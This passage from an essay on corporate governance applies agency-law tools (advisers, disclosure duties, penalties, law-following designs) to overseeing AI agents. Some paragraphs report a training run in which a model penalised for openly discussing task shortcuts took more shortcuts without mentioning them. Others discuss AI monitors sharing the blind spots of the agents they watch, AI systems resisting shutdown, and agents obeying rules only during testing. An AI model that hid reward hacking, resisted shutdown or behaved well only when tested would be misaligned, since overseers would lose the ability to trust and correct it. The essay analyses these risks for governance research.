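The owners may be able to make up for James's greater skill by pooling their money to hire an adviser who understands his deals, since checking a deal may take less skill than inventing it. If James gets his advantage from experts or software, the owners may be able to buy the same help.

But it is hard to choose an expert without some expertise. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that people often hire an agent because they lack a skill that they would also need to check the agent's work. Kolt is writing about AI agents, software that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Kolt thinks using some AI agents to monitor others is promising but potentially dangerous. The monitors have the same weaknesses as the agents they watch, and people who trust the monitors may rely on AI more heavily, so a failure would do more damage.

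The adviser may also side with the controller, who can offer advisers the same kinds of rewards he offers directors. Suppose a loyal adviser recognizes 90% of bad deals, but there is a 20% chance that the adviser secretly works for James and objects to nothing. The owners can then expect to catch 72% of bad deals, which is below the 75% they needed when half the proposals were bad.

Hiring several advisers helps only if they make different mistakes. If each of three advisers misses 30% of bad deals and their errors are independent, all three miss only 2.7% of them. If the advisers are copies of the same AI system, they may all miss the same 30%. A controller with access to that system can also find out in advance which deals it will approve.

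The disagreement over hiring skilled advisers depends largely on whether owners can find advisers whose interests and mistakes are independent of the controller's. Owners can test an adviser's skill on past deals whose outcomes they already know. Loyalty is harder to test, because an adviser who plans to betray them on one large deal has good reason to perform well until then. Advisers therefore seem safer as an addition to simple rules than as a replacement for them.

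### The same legal tools applied to AI

Writers on AI have considered many of these tools because a person who relies on an AI agent can be in the same position as Buyer's other owners. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the goals that designers give an AI system to an incomplete contract, which does not state what to do in every situation. People use laws and social norms to help fill the gaps in their contracts, and the paper calls for AI systems that can do the same. In company law, the duty of loyalty fills similar gaps.

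Under the common law, an agent must tell the person he works for about important facts and must prove that he disclosed enough. Kolt suggests that the law could also presume an AI agent disloyal until it explains how its actions serve the user. But researchers cannot yet reliably establish what an AI system "knows" or whether it reports this accurately, so a judge might be unable to assess the explanation. A judge would have the same difficulty with James's evidence.

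A finding at Google shows how a penalty can undermine disclosure. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that training penalized a model for shortcuts, or ways to score well without properly doing the task, that it discussed openly in its written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%.

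If those signs are a good measure of how many shortcuts there were, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80. An observer who counted only the mentioned ones would have thought the problem had shrunk by a tenth. In a similar run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

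This was one small training run, not part of any released model, and an AI system in training is not a company director. Still, the incentive is similar. If James is penalized whenever he admits a conflict but rarely when he hides one, he will admit fewer. The penalty for concealment should therefore be much heavier than any penalty for a conflict he reveals. Most countries in the survey by Djankov and colleagues already tended toward this.

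Fines and prison may not deter AI agents at all because, as Kolt notes, the agents do not by default value money or freedom. Designers could make an agent care about its own money, but Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law is meant to prevent. An agent that valued its freedom might also resist being shut down.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, assume the opposite, that future AI systems will have goals of their own whether or not anyone intends it. They argue that threats would add little deterrence because such a system would already expect people to shut it down. In the penalty calculation, F includes only what the offender would lose by breaking the rule, so a punishment he expects anyway adds nothing to F.

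Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as corporations can. Humans and AI systems could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because the victim of a breach would no longer exist to sue. But many small trades could make continued cooperation worth more to both sides than conflict. An AI system with property would also have something to lose, and Salib and Goldstein regard these rights as necessary for imposing legal duties on it.

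Salib and Goldstein's proposal resembles a founder treating investors well because he hopes to raise money again. One weakness it shares with shareholder votes is that people would have to recognize which trades were good for them. Salib and Goldstein also acknowledge that human labor may eventually have no value to trade, though they expect this to take longer than many people think.

*Law-Following AI* (O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that designers should build AI agents to obey human laws, an approach that does not rely on punishment. An earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*, describes an AI system that is itself motivated to obey the law, whether or not the person it works for wants it to. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) says the agents would have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person.

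This corresponds to one of the reasons Enriques gives for an insider's restraint, the bad feeling of breaking a rule. If breaking the law felt as bad to James as losing $30, he would leave the trucks alone even if nobody could catch him. Designers may be able to give an AI agent something like this conscience, which lawmakers cannot give a human controller.

Someone would still have to check that an AI agent obeys the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) considers it essential to verify, before giving AI agents government power, that they will obey the law even when someone instructs them not to. Specialists could do this once for everyone who later relies on the agent, so each user would need less skill. But the specialists would have to be able to recognize an agent that obeyed the law only during testing.
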